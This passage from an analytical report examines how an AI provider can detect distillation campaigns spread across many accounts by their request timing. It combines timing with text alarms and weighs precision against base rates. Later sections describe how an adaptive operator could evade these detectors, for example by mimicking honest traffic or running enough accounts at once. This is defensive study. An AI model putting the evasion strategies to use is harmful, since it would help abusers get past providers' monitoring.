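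### When an honest company looks like a campaign

In the live tests, Khilar's classifier gave the same label to the honest company, which divides one queue of jobs among ten accounts, and to a campaign that chose accounts at random. The label was accurate about timing, because both used the same kind of dispatcher.

Even if a detector finds every shared pool and never flags unrelated customers, its precision therefore depends on how many of the pools are abusive:

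precision = abusive pools / (abusive pools + honest pools)

| Honest pools per campaign | Precision | Groups to review per campaign found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 9% | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 101 |

This is the same base-rate problem that the single-session detector has, but reducing false timing matches wouldn't solve it here. The provider can exclude accounts that belong to one billing organisation, since it already knows they are related, but resellers, aggregators and teams that share credentials remain. In each hour on Chutes, Khilar found about one group of real accounts with a rotating dispatcher, among 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. The share of such groups that are abusive is unknown.

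A second kind of evidence can raise precision considerably. Suppose timing flags ten honest pools for every campaign, and a text alarm flags 90% of those campaigns but only 1% of those honest pools. If a provider investigates only pools flagged by both, about 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% of its cases will be campaigns.

The benefit is smaller if the same honest customers trigger both alarms. Suppose one of the ten honest pools belongs to a company running benchmark tests, and the text alarm flags such pools 80% of the time, roughly the rate in the earlier text-monitoring tests. Precision then falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.09), or about 50%. So a provider still needs to ask what a company does with the answers before suspending the accounts.

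Timing works best after another alarm has flagged some accounts for suspected distillation. The provider then only has to look for accounts that share a dispatcher with those, rather than for shared dispatchers among thousands of accounts. But if the first alarm wrongly flags an honest company's account, timing will lead the provider to the company's other accounts too.

### Campaigns that text misses

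Khilar also compared what timing and text would catch in the same kinds of campaign. The text results come from the companion study. They include how often a detector caught a campaign in a given week, and how much a small student model improved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on 3,000 of the campaign's questions and answers.

| Campaign's prompts | Student's gain, percentage points | Caught by text, share of weeks |
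| --- | --- | --- |
| Public maths problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary prompts | 7.6 | 57% |
| Prompts chosen to resemble ordinary traffic | 2.2 | 4% |

Timing adds the most for the campaign in the last row. If that campaign uses its accounts in round-robin order, a search of all accounts could find it without any text evidence. If it chooses accounts at random, the provider must first know a few of them, and the text alarm is unlikely to identify them.

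This comparison combines separate experiments, and nobody ran one campaign through both detectors. A search of all accounts found a round-robin pool in the live tests but missed the simulated ones in the production trace. The gains also come from one small student model and one subject. They suggest that hiding a campaign's purpose can make its data less useful, but relays may avoid this problem because their customers supply prompts that are both genuine and useful.

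### Traffic that timing cannot distinguish

Some campaigns produce exactly the same pattern of start and end times as honest customers do. No timing test can separate the two, however much data it uses. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest customers with that pattern also catches only 1% of the campaigns with it.

Khilar's companion study gives a version of this limit for whole weeks. Suppose an honest group that behaves the same way as the campaign appears in half of all weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. The detector can then catch the campaign in at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 2% of the weeks in which it is active. A higher detection rate would require more false alarms or a measurement on which the two groups differ.

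Imitating honest traffic can slow an operator down considerably, though. Khilar simulated an operator who knew all the detectors and tried various ways to avoid them amid real Chutes traffic. When quotas were tight and the operator could run only a few requests at once, the fastest method that avoided detection kept 55% to 61% of the original speed. Copying the pace of human customers kept only 11% to 15%. With loose quotas, avoiding detection reduced speed by almost nothing.

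An operator who adapts could also make it harder to find the rest of a pool from a few known accounts. Khilar considers finding accounts this way most useful against campaigns that use common client software with its usual settings, and says the documented campaigns did so. Anthropic's February report doesn't name the software, so the claim about those campaigns is an inference from the report's description of load balancing.

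Text monitoring and quotas can make imitation harder. A text monitor can classify an account with more confidence after processing more of its prompts, so a campaign has reason to spread its requests over more accounts. If the campaign has fewer workers than accounts, some workers must switch between accounts, and each switch leaves a small trace in the timing. An operator who can run enough accounts at once avoids this switching, and the proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously suggests that some operators can.
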